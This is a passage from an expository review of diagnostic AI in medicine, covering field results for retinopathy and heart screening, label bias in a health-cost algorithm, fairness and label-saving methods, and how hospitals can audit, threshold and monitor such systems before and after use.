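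Later tests in other countries produced somewhat lower but often good results. A Singaporean system had a sensitivity of 90.5% and a specificity of 91.6% in the country's national screening programme. *Translational Applications of Retinal Biomarkers* reports that its AUROC ranged from 0.889 to 0.983 across ten external datasets, though the datasets differed in cameras, image quality, reference standards and definitions of disease that needs referral. In China, a national system tested on 47,000 patients had a sensitivity of 83.3% and a specificity of 92.5%, according to the review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*.

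Two further studies tested systems where specialists are scarce. Gulshan, Rajan and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of a Deep-Learning Algorithm vs Manual Grading for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy in India*, tested Google's system at two Indian eye hospitals. It had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 92% at one hospital, and 92% and 95% at the other. Bellemo, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence using deep learning to screen for referable and vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy in Africa*, tested 1,574 Zambians with a system trained on patients in Singapore. It had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 89%.

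The Zambian result suggests that a model trained abroad can work in Africa. The signs of diabetic retinopathy, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits, look much the same in most people, and few other common conditions produce the same pattern. Lung scarring, by contrast, is common in Lusaka but rare in many of the places where developers get their data. These accuracy studies also miss much of what can go wrong in a clinic. In the Chinese study, only 40,665 of the 47,000 patients had images good enough to grade, so the published accuracy excludes about 13% of patients.

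### What happened in Thai clinics

Google's researchers faced this problem when they introduced their system in Thailand, which had about 1,500 ophthalmologists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics. Nurses there had been sending photographs to specialists and waiting up to ten weeks for a reply, while the new system could respond within minutes.

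In the first six months, the system refused to grade 21% of 1,838 images because their quality was too low. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken enough for patients' pupils to open wide, as the camera required. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected photographs in which they could clearly see part of the retina. The software ran on a remote server, so slow connections kept patients waiting. When the internet failed for two hours at one clinic, it screened only about half its usual number of patients that day.

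Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere. For some this meant losing a day's work for a disease they might not have, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

Suppose a system detects 90% of disease in the images it accepts and rejects the images of 21% of patients. If disease is as common in those patients as in the rest and none of them make the journey, the programme finds only 71% of the disease. Rejected images can also create a gap between groups. Older people are more likely to have cataracts, which blur the photograph, so the system will probably reject their images more often. Comparing sensitivity by age among accepted images would not reveal this gap.

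In Thailand, rooms that were too bright and a poor internet connection were bigger obstacles than accuracy, and more labels would not have fixed either. Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, later ran the system at nine Thai primary-care sites with 7,651 patients. It detected 91% of sight-threatening disease, compared with 85% for the retina specialists who checked the same images, and both had a specificity of 95%. Newer equipment is designed to avoid the lighting and internet problems. In Liberia, for example, Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, evaluated a smartphone-based camera that works without eye drops and whose software runs offline.

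### Health costs as a substitute for a clinical label

Developers sometimes train models on data that hospitals or insurers already record, in place of expert labels. The best-known failure of this approach came from the US, which has many specialists, but developers have a stronger temptation to use it where specialists are scarce.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The extra care was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but judging those needs would have required clinicians to assess each patient, so the developers trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

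Black patients in the data had lower healthcare costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. The algorithm learned this difference and gave Black patients lower scores. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. If the algorithm had scored equally ill patients alike, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of this group instead of 17.7%.

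A test against the training label, cost, would have found almost nothing wrong, because the algorithm was well calibrated for cost. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem only because they also had records of diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure, so a hospital that had only bills could not have found it.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to test a label that combined predicted costs with predicted health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%. The test used records, so it doesn't show how many more patients received help. In 2019, New York's regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company, asking it to investigate the algorithm or stop using it. How much has changed is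 still an open question, which Obermeyer revisited in *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode from the American health-policy organisation KFF.

### A heart algorithm that worked in Nigeria

The Nigerian trial of heart screening around childbirth, reviewed by Segun-Omosehin and colleagues, also used an algorithm whose developers did not need clinicians to label each case. In *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019) trained the original version on data from about 45,000 Mayo Clinic patients in the US who had had both an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, and an ultrasound scan of the heart. The label was the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, as measured from the scan.

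Adedinsewo and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population*, randomised women at six Nigerian hospitals to AI-guided screening or usual care. Using digital stethoscope recordings, the algorithm detected weak heart muscle, later confirmed by ultrasound, in 24 of 587 women. Usual care detected it in 12 of 608. A version of the algorithm that used a full electrocardiogram found 20 cases, which was not significantly more than usual care.

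The algorithm may have transferred partly because of its label. The amount of blood a heart pumps is a physical quantity that means the same in Minnesota and Nigeria, whereas a hospital bill also reflects what a patient can afford. The equipment may also have helped, because the trial supplied the recording devices and the signals didn't depend on what each hospital owned. The trial also arranged ultrasound scans, so patients with a positive result could get a diagnosis without a long journey. It didn't vary any of these features, so it can't show which of them mattered.

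Finding twice as many cases as usual care doesn't show that the algorithm is as sensitive in Nigeria as in the US. The trial data can be used to check this, because the women in the screening group had an ultrasound scan whether or not the algorithm flagged them.

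## Tests of remedies: saving labels, pooling data and training for fairness

A method can halve the number of expert labels a model needs without helping the patients for whom the model works worst. Tests of label-saving methods often report only average performance, so they can't show whether those patients benefit.

### Pretraining and adapting a model

Pretraining lets a network learn what medical images look like before it is given any diagnoses. In one method, developers make two altered copies of each X-ray, for example by cropping it and changing the contrast, and train the network to match copies of the same original. They then keep the network fixed and use labelled cases only to train a small classifier on its output.

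To test whether pretraining changes racial gaps, Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained 22 networks on up to 180,300 X-rays from Boston, some with this method and others with disease labels or written reports. For some networks they used a smaller set with equal numbers of images from each of five racial categories. In the diagnostic models built on these networks, racial groups at the same hospital still differed in false alarms at the shared threshold, but not significantly in AUROC. Each diagnostic model could learn from up to 100,000 labelled images, so the experiment doesn't show how pretraining affects different groups when a hospital has only a few hundred labels.

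In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of adapting Rad-DINO, a chest X-ray network pretrained without labels. The simplest trained only a linear classifier for each finding. The second added a small network with about 600,000 parameters. The third, attention pooling, had about 38 million parameters. It used four layers of Rad-DINO instead of only the last and learned which parts of the image mattered for each finding.

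Attention pooling did best on all eight labels tested in MIMIC-CXR. Compared with the linear classifier, it raised the AUROC from 0.791 to 0.855 for pneumonia and from 0.908 to 0.944 for fluid around the lung. But its effect on subgroups was unpredictable. Racial gaps in AUROC grew for pneumonia but shrank for lung lesions. Only the gaps between X-ray views shrank fairly steadily as the method became more complex.

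Gupta and colleagues measured only AUROC, so their comparison can't detect the gaps in false alarms that Lotfinia and colleagues found. They also trained on 332,249 images with labels extracted from reports, whereas a clinic with few labels might do better with the linear classifier, which has far fewer parameters to learn.

### Choosing which cases experts label

Active learning aims to have experts label the images that will improve a model most. A simple version selects the images for which the model's predictions are least certain. *Generative Active Learning for Label-Efficient Pan-Organ Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate version called EvoDiff. It uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to create synthetic ultrasound images that should be informative. It then finds the real unlabelled images most similar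 to them, and experts label only those.

The advantage was largest when the fewest images were labelled. With 10% labelled, a standard network trained on images selected by EvoDiff had an average sensitivity 15 points higher than one trained on randomly chosen images. With 30% labelled, the difference disappeared.

Results for neck-artery scans show why average accuracy is a poor test of such methods. Only 18% of these scans were abnormal. With 10% of the images labelled, choosing the most uncertain ones gave the second-highest accuracy of the methods tested, but the model detected only 18% of abnormal cases. It detected 19% with random choice and 42% with EvoDiff, although specificity was 6 points lower with EvoDiff than with random choice.

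Duan and colleagues estimate that EvoDiff reduces labelling work by 24% to 84%. They timed six radiologists and assumed that an image chosen by EvoDiff takes as long to label as a random one. That assumption is doubtful, because EvoDiff is designed to move from easy images to uncertain ones, which probably take longer and lead to more mistakes. On average, the three senior radiologists labelled about 70% of the images correctly and the three junior ones about 67%. EvoDiff also needs some labels to start with, and in this study a tenth of the images were already labelled.

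The method carried over to new hospitals. On seven datasets that supplied no training images, models trained on images selected by EvoDiff beat those trained on randomly selected images in 42 of 45 comparisons. Duan and colleagues report results by organ and dataset, but not by age, sex or other patient group. A method that finds more cases of a rare disease could still overlook the few patients who look different from the rest.

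### Labels from language models

Language models can label reports more cheaply than experts can, and a hospital can send the doubtful cases to a radiologist. In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) tested this on chest X-ray reports. They trained four copies of a language model to mark body parts and findings that the report calls present, absent or uncertain. If the confidence scores of at least 90% or 95% of the marks in a report pass their thresholds, the software accepts all the marks. Otherwise, an expert reviews the report.

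The software could label 55% to 90% of reports in this way, with a match score of 0.86 to 0.92. The score is correct marks divided by the total of correct, false and missing marks. An expert needs one to three minutes to mark a report fully, so 50,000 reports would take roughly 800 to 2,500 hours. Leaving 45% of them to experts would take 360 to 1,125 hours, and probably more, since the doubtful reports are likely to take longer.

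A finding that the software overlooks has no confidence score, so it can't trigger expert review of the report. In an earlier test of the same approach, the software missed about 20% of the findings that reports described as definitely present. Uncertain findings were hardest to mark. When the researchers had only 50 expert-labelled reports, adding synthetic reports raised the score for uncertain findings from 0.61 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect.

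Shetty and colleagues give results by type of finding, not by patient group, and all 100 test reports came from Boston and Stanford. Radiologists elsewhere may use other phrases or another language. If the software assigns low confidence to their reports, their hospital will have to review more of them, but if it assigns high confidence to wrong labels, the hospital will get biased labels without knowing it. Experts could detect such errors by checking a random sample of accepted reports from each site.

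### Training across hospitals

Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient records. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own cases and sends the updated parameters to a central server. The server averages them, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more cases, and returns the averaged model for another round of training.

Federated learning can let a small clinic use patterns learned from many more patients. But if the clinic supplies 500 of 50,000 cases, it has only 1% of the weight when the hospitals' models are averaged, so the shared model may still fit its patients poorly. The method also leaves each hospital's labels unchanged. If one clinic overlooks faint disease, its errors affect the shared model, and experts at the other hospitals can't re-read its images to find those errors.

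*The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, a review, lists federated learning among proposed ways to improve models' performance across hospitals and patient groups. It also notes that most studies of models that combine several kinds of patient data report only overall performance. For a small clinic, the most useful test would compare the federated model with the clinic's own model on local patients, because an average over all hospitals would mostly reflect the large hospitals.

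### More data or a different label

A clinic that finds a performance gap may not know whether to collect more cases or to question its labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a tool intended to help clinics choose between the two using a small sample. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each case and then reconstructs it, on samples of different sizes from each group. It then uses the change in reconstruction error with sample size to calculate how hard each group's cases are to learn. The result is the base-2 logarithm of an estimated sample size, so a difference of 1 between groups means that one group needs twice as many cases as the other.

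The tool compares these values for each group separately and for both together:

- If the groups differ for the same label, the label may not mean the same thing in both. The developer should compare other possible labels and choose the one with the smallest difference.
- If combining the groups makes the cases no harder to learn, the developer should collect equal numbers from each group.
- If combining them makes the cases harder to learn, one group's cases are probably more varied, and the developer should collect more from that group.

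Gulamali and colleagues first tried this on the health-cost problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found. In a sample of 1,024 patients, Black and white patients predicted to have high total costs differed by 0.47, which corresponds to about 39% more cases. When the label was the number of active chronic conditions, the difference was no longer statistically significant. AEquity therefore identified the better label, but only because the dataset already contained one.

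The researchers then used 512 X-rays from Black patients and 512 from white patients to decide how to collect a training set of 30,000. They report that this reduced the racial gap in AUROC by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding. The AUROCs themselves are less impressive:

| Finding | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly collapsed lung | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
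| Collapsed lung | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Consolidation | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Black patients benefited for the first two findings. For pneumonia, the gap shrank because the model got worse for white patients. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), the model got worse for everyone. With a more accurate network, the largest gaps hardly changed, going from 7.4 to 7.0 points for a collapsed lung and from 5.3 to 5.1 for consolidation.

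A third test, predicting deaths from survey data, used samples of only 400 people. The racial gap fell by up to 80% after the researchers prioritised data from Black participants. But the tool's rule is to prioritise the group with the higher value, and the published values are higher for white participants (7.0 against 6.6). Either the values contain an error, or the improvement doesn't support the rule.

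Gulamali and colleagues did not test AEquity for label bias in X-rays because they had no better labels for comparison. They acknowledge that the tool can't identify the cause of a difference between groups. A high value could mean that clinicians label a group inconsistently or that the disease varies more in that group, and an expert would still have to re-read some images to find out which.

### Fairness training at home and elsewhere

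Fairness training changes how a model learns from the data a developer already has. Some methods give more weight to small groups or to groups for which the model makes more errors. Adversarial methods train a second network to predict the patient's group from the model's representation, and penalise the model when the prediction is correct.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested both approaches in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*). They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston, varying the finding, the patient attribute, the training method and its settings.

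Fairness training worked on other patients from Boston. With ordinary training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Some fairness methods closed this gap while keeping AUROC similar. However, among models that predicted "no finding", those with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis tended to have larger differences in calibration error between groups.

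The researchers then tested the models on five other archives. Models with a high AUROC in Boston generally had a high AUROC elsewhere, but small gaps did not carry over as reliably. In 5 of the 16 combinations of finding and attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three others, the correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was positive but weak. The strongest correlation, 0.98, was for gaps between age groups in detecting fluid around the lung.

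A model that performs equally well across groups at one hospital can develop a gap at another. One model trained at Stanford underdiagnosed men and women at almost the same rate there. In Boston, its underdiagnosis rate was 3.9 points higher than at Stanford for women but only 0.8 points higher for men, so it underdiagnosed women more often.

Yang and colleagues suggest picking models that encode little demographic information for use at new hospitals. On average, this produced smaller gaps between groups at other hospitals than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston, and an adversarial method did best. The proof that removing group information can't help doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the training and test data have the same distribution, and these data came from different hospitals. But the published p-values, as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, greatly overstate the certainty of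 a comparison across 42 settings.

Gupta and colleagues provide evidence against relying on this rule. When they varied which layers of Rad-DINO the classifier used, classifiers using the early layers, which encoded race least, had some of the largest subgroup gaps. However, Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a threshold, whereas Gupta and colleagues compared AUROCs. Developers should therefore measure gaps directly where possible and use the amount of demographic information only as a rough guide.

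### Newer claims of fairness without loss of accuracy

In August 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published a method called CMAC-MMD, which Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification*, had described in a preprint. It trains a model to have similar levels of certainty across combinations of attributes such as age, sex and race. Clinicians don't need to supply these attributes when they use the model. Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026) reports the main results, in which the gap is the difference in sensitivity between subgroups:

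| Task | Gap before | Gap after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 50 points | 26 points | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Glaucoma | 41 points | 31 points | 0.71 | 0.72 |

These results agree with those of Yang and colleagues, who also narrowed gaps at the home hospital without lowering AUROC. It is unclear whether the improvement carries over to other hospitals. The skin model was also tested on 12,000 images from another collection, but Yesil Science does not report the gaps for that test. The remaining gaps are large, although chance may account for part of them if some combinations of age and sex contain few cancers.

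*FairMed-VLM* reports similar success across six sets of medical images. Average accuracy rose from 73.1% to 78.3%, and its fairness measure, the demographic parity gap, fell from 14.2% to 6.2%. This gap is the difference between groups in how often a model gives a positive result, whether or not the patients are ill. If a disease is twice as common in older people, an accurate model should flag more of them, so a smaller gap could mean that the model misses more disease in that group.

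*Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) found that when group sizes were very unequal, giving some groups more weight worked better than directly penalising the performance gap between groups. Whether fairness training for one attribute also helped with others depended heavily on how balanced the groups were.

In a German pneumonia study, fairness training narrowed one gap between men and women but widened another. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Fairness-aware training improves pneumonia AI performance across sexes*, Haupt and colleagues combined equal sampling of men and women with adversarial training. The overall AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.864, and the gap in false alarms shrank. But sensitivity improved more in men, so that gap grew from 2.0 to 5.6 points. The apparent harm to women is uncertain because the test included 250 men and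 250 women with pneumonia, and if sensitivity was around 80%, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 7 points.

### Local thresholds and recalibration

A hospital can often adjust a model without retraining it, for example by setting a local threshold, the score at which the model flags a patient as ill. Staff collect the model's scores for a sample of patients, have experts establish who is ill, and choose the threshold that flags the desired share of the ill patients. This can correct for a scanner that lowers every score, but it can't make the model better at distinguishing ill patients from healthy ones.

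How reliable a threshold is depends on the number of ill patients used to set it. Suppose a clinic wants a sensitivity of 90% and chooses the highest threshold that flags 18 of 20 ill patients. The sensitivity in future patients could then be from about 68% to 97% (a 95% range). With 90 of 100 ill patients flagged, the range is 82% to 94%. If 10% of patients have the disease, finding 100 ill patients in a random sample requires about 1,000 labels.

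A clinic could need fewer labels if it set the threshold by the false positive rate, because most patients are healthy. Labelling about 111 patients would give it 100 healthy ones. But this method doesn't control how many ill patients the model misses, and it failed in the mammography experiment when the tuning labels for Hologic images were biased.

Recalibration adjusts the scores themselves so that they match local risks. A common formula is:

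new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted risk. Changing a raises or lowers every patient's predicted risk. For example, halving everyone's odds turns a risk of 20% into about 11%. Changing b makes the predicted risks more or less extreme. As long as b is positive, patients stay in the same order of risk, so AUROC does not change.

Adjusting only a requires the least information, but the clinic must still know how common the disease is among its patients. If 20 of 200 patients in a random sample are ill, the true share could be between 7% and 15%. If 100 of 1,000 are ill, the range narrows to between 8% and 12%. Labels that miss faint disease would make the adjusted risks too low, however large the sample.

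Setting separate thresholds for different groups multiplies this work. Finding 100 ill patients in each of four groups would require labelling about 4,000 patients at a prevalence of 10%, which would take 200 hours of expert time if three experts each spent one minute per image. Small groups would take longest to recruit.

There is also a dispute over whether hospitals should use separate thresholds at all. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining thresholds before retraining, but they didn't test whether changing them would help. They cite earlier work by Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by using different thresholds for different X-ray views, which doesn't require recording a patient's race.

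The main objection to setting a separate threshold for each group is that two patients with the same risk could get different decisions because of their group. It is strongest when the scores are well calibrated in every group. If the same score means a higher risk in one group than in another, a shared threshold already treats patients with equal risk differently, and recalibrating each group's scores would correct this.

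Testing people at the same level of risk can still leave more disease undetected in one group. In the Ugandan tuberculosis programme, older women had a lower risk than younger men with the same score. Score thresholds based on equal risk would therefore be much higher for older women, and the software would miss more of those who had tuberculosis. Thresholds based on equal sensitivity would find more of these women, but would also send women for sputum tests at a lower risk of tuberculosis than men.

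Lowering the threshold for everyone avoids treating groups differently, but a clinic then has to follow up more false alarms. The worst-served group may also still gain less than the average patient, as happened with rare findings in the Boston archive.

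## Clinical audit before a hospital uses a system

A hospital that buys a diagnostic system usually can't retrain it, but can decide whether to use it, for which patients and under what supervision. A clinical audit provides evidence for those decisions. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a detailed procedure, and is also a chapter of Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021). Auditors using it look for the worst mistakes a system can make, which may not be apparent from its average performance.

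### The five steps

Liu and colleagues adapted a general AI auditing framework for medicine. Both versions use failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a machine could fail and the consequences of each. A failure mode is a tendency to make errors under particular conditions. A correct answer can also count as an error if the model reached it for the wrong reason. For example, a model might correctly classify a skin lesion as malignant because a surgeon has drawn on the skin around it, but relying on such marks could make it misclassify another patient's lesion.

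| Step | Developer | Hospital | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | States what the system is for | Checks that this matches its plans and states the benefit it expects | Statements of intended use and intended impact |
| Map the risks | Lists known weaknesses | Maps what happens to patients before and after the system's output | A ranked list of possible failures |
| Collect documents | Supplies descriptions of the data and model, earlier tests and a way to run new cases | Gathers local cases and labels | A file of evidence |
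| Test | Reviews errors, compares subgroups and tries to make the system fail | Does the same with local cases, as far as its access allows | Error rates and suspected failure modes |
| Reflect | Retrains the model, moves the threshold or changes the instructions | Adds human checks, restricts use or withdraws the system | A decision and a summary report |

The thesis illustrates the procedure with a system that detects hip fractures on emergency X-rays. The scope included what staff do after a positive result, which is to admit the patient under the orthopaedic team and order more imaging if necessary. An auditor needs to know these steps because the harm from a false alarm depends on them. The intended benefits included faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans.

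The auditors ranked the risks by scoring each possible failure from 1 to 4 for both severity and frequency. A severity of 4 meant the failure could injure or kill a patient, and a frequency of 4 meant it could happen several times a day. The full method adds a third score for how likely staff are to notice the failure in time. The hip-fracture audit left this out because staff would have had trouble noticing most of the failures.

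Liu and colleagues warn that the combined score, called the risk priority number, only ranks risks and does not measure safety. If an auditor multiplies the two scores, a deadly failure that happens less than once in six months (4 × 1) gets the same number as a trivial one that happens several times a day (1 × 4). A hospital should therefore look at every potentially deadly failure, whatever its rank.

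A datasheet that describes how the developer collected and labelled the training data is often more useful to the hospital than the data itself, since it can show which patients were scarce. The hospital doesn't necessarily need the data, because a model can make almost no errors on its training cases and still fail elsewhere. The hospital also needs a way to submit its own cases and see the output, such as a website, which lets the developer keep the model's code private.

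Testing starts with experts examining the false alarms and missed cases for shared features. In the hip-fracture audit, patients with abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease, were over-represented among the errors. The auditors then labelled all the hips with such abnormalities and found an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. They could easily have missed this problem if they had compared results only by age and sex. They recommended further monitoring, and excluding patients with deformed hips if the problem was confirmed.

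Subgroup tests cover the groups that medical studies usually report, such as age bands, and groups suggested by the task. A model for collapsed lungs, for instance, may learn to recognise the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. It would then do well on patients who already have a drain and badly on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Hospitals rarely record such details in a form that an auditor can search, so someone has to label them. The risk ranking helps auditors decide which groups to label first.

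The last kind of test is a stress test, in which the auditor deliberately changes an input and checks how the output responds. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which the left and right markers on chest X-rays, and the position of the patient's shoulders, caused a Covid-19 model to make errors.

The hip-fracture audit shows that the procedure can find a serious failure even when a system's average performance is good. But it is a single example, and its auditors knew the system well because they had helped build it. Liu and colleagues want developers and hospitals to audit together, but acknowledge that few people have both the clinical and technical skills needed.

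### Asking who might be harmed

Mapping the risks requires a list of patient groups, and interviews are one way to produce it. In interviews about three Stanford tools, Mahamadou and colleagues asked whether any groups of patients or clinicians might be more likely to be harmed than others.

The interviews identified six groups for LabAlert, which predicts when a repeat blood test will show no change; four for SendOff, which predicts readmission; and one for HeartRead, which screens heart tracings. Some interviewees described how the harm would occur. One clinician explained that a patient's haemoglobin may look stable after a bleed, but doctors still want several more days of tests when they restart a blood-thinning drug. LabAlert might flag those tests as unnecessary.

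For SendOff, a developer said that earlier versions performed worse for frail patients and for those with diabetes, mental illness or weakened immunity. This is stronger evidence than a hypothetical concern, and an auditor could ask for the figures. The concern about patients with limited English was instead that they may misread discharge instructions written in English and return to hospital as a result. A translated leaflet might help them more than a better prediction.

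The 20 individual interviews and two patient focus groups took between 12 and 22 hours in total. Many hospitals could manage that, and a smaller one could start with a few conversations about a single tool. But all three tools were assessed at one wealthy academic centre, and the groups at risk elsewhere may be different. Mahamadou and colleagues also note that routine records often lack reliable information on language or housing, so a hospital may have to start recording this information before it can test how a tool performs for the groups concerned.

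### A silent trial with few readers

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on current patients without showing its output to the clinicians who treat them. Suppose a hospital with few experts to read images does this for 2,000 patients, and the model flags 300. The experts read the images of all 300 and of a random 200 of the other 1,700, without knowing which patients the model flagged.

| | Patients | Read by experts | Ill among those read | Estimated total ill |
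|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 300 | 90 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 1,700 | 200 | 2 | 17 |

Each unflagged patient whose case the experts read represents 8.5 unflagged patients, so the two missed cases they found imply about 17 in total. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 90/107, or 84%. Without this weighting, the estimate would wrongly be 90/92, or 98%.

Even the correct estimate is very uncertain. The exact 95% interval for 2 in 200 runs from 0.12% to 3.6%, or between 2 and 61 missed cases among the 1,700, so the sensitivity could be from about 60% to 98%. A third missed case in the sample would have lowered the estimated sensitivity to 78%. The positive predictive value is much more certain, at 30% with an interval of 25% to 35%, because the experts reviewed every flagged patient.

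Reading every flagged patient finds false alarms for the error review, but it's an inefficient way to measure sensitivity. If the experts had instead read 500 patients chosen at random from all 2,000, they would have found about 27 ill ones, and the interval for sensitivity would have been roughly 67% to 94%. A hospital mainly worried about missed disease should read only some of the flagged patients and more of the unflagged ones.

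Estimates are much less certain for subgroups. Suppose the patients, flagged patients, true cases and expert readings are all split evenly between women and men. If one of the two missed cases is a woman and the other a man, the estimated sensitivity is 84% for both sexes. If both are women, it is 73% for women and 100% for men. Even if the model is equally good for both sexes, there is a 50% chance that both missed cases will be of the same sex and produce a 27-point gap.

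A group that makes up 10% of the patients would have about 9 detected cases and 170 unflagged patients, and the experts would have reviewed about 20 of those unflagged patients. If none of the 20 were ill, the estimated sensitivity would be 100%, but the true sensitivity could be as low as 24%.

### Where to spend the next labels

If the experts have time to read 400 more patients, the hospital should choose them at random from those the system did not flag, because the uncertainty about sensitivity comes from the patients nobody has read. If the experts have then found 6 cases among 600 unflagged patients in total, the interval for sensitivity narrows to between 71% and 94%.

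The hospital may do better by using the model's scores to divide the 1,700 unflagged patients into an upper band of the 300 with the highest scores and a lower band of the other 1,400. The first 200 readings would include about 35 patients from the upper band and 165 from the lower. With 400 more readings, the experts could read the rest of the upper band and bring the number read in the lower band to 300. If they found 14 cases in the upper band and none in the lower sample, at most about 17 cases would remain in the lower band, and the sensitivity would be between 74% and 87%.

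This works best when the ill patients the model misses score just below its threshold. It would have been less useful in the HIV clinic in Maputo, where most of the missed tuberculosis patients had X-rays that the software classified as normal. The hospital therefore has to keep sampling patients with low scores.

To learn about a small group, the experts can read more of its unflagged patients. Reading the remaining 150 in the 10% group would show how many ill patients the model missed among those 200 people. But the group would still have only about 11 ill patients. If the model found 9 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity in future patients would be 52% to 95%. To narrow this interval, the hospital would have to run the trial for longer or combine its results with other hospitals'.

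None of these intervals accounts for mistakes by the experts, who may miss the same faint disease as the model. Following up some of the patients whom both considered healthy would help to reveal these missed cases.

### Performance floors and the decision to use a system

A performance floor is the lowest performance a hospital will accept for a group, set before it sees the results. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, recommend a floor for every group chosen in advance, and recommend that the hospital not use the system for any group where it performs below that floor. They contrast this with the usual practice of reporting poor performance afterwards as a limitation.

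Such floors are still rare. Saleem and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of AI in emergency departments, published between January 2015 and February 2025. None set a floor, and only one gave proper results by subgroup. That study tested a model for severe Covid-19 at 12 hospitals in one health system and reported AUROCs with confidence intervals by sex and by race or ethnicity. None of the 23 studies systematically compared performance by income, insurance or deprivation. The review is small and did not formally grade the quality of the studies, but this probably matters little for the main finding because a floor is easy to recognise.

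A hospital that sets a minimum performance for each patient group also needs a rule for uncertain results. Suppose the minimum sensitivity is 80%, and the system's true sensitivity in one group is 75%. If the hospital tests the system on 20 ill patients from that group and compares only the estimated sensitivity with the minimum, the system has a 41% chance of passing. With 100 ill patients, the chance falls to 15%. A stricter rule would require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above the minimum. With 20 ill patients, a system would then have to detect all 20 to pass, and many good systems would fail.

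A sensible compromise is to allow three outcomes. The system passes if the whole interval is above the floor and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is "not yet known" and the hospital needs more data. Meanwhile, it can continue the silent trial or have a clinician read every case in that group. In the trial of 2,000 patients, the result would be "not yet known" with a floor of 80%, because the estimate is 84% but the interval extends down to 60%.

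Restricting use works only if staff can recognise the affected patients before the system reads their images. A radiographer may notice a badly deformed hip, for example, but can't identify a group that only software can distinguish. Liu and colleagues also warn that restrictions can create a two-tier service if the excluded patients receive worse care. Before excluding any patients, the hospital should therefore decide who will read their images.

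A fixed floor for sensitivity ignores the care patients receive now, which is the strongest argument against it. If the only clinician in a district finds 60% of cases and a system finds 70%, refusing the system because the floor is 80% would leave more disease undetected. This is a reason to measure existing care and take it into account when setting the floor, but it doesn't justify a lower floor for one group just because that group already receives poor care. The hospital could use the system in that district while it looks for something better.

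### Repeated checks

A system that passes an audit can get worse later, when the hospital buys a new scanner or the mix of patients changes. Saleem and colleagues describe a tool for predicting hospital admission whose accuracy fell from 83% to 74% in real use. In another study, two AUROCs fell from 0.91 to 0.85 and from 0.89 to 0.80 when the researchers moved from past records to live patients. Such a drop may come from the difference between tidy records and live data. A silent trial would reveal that kind of drop before anyone relied on the system, but only repeated checks can detect a decline that begins later.

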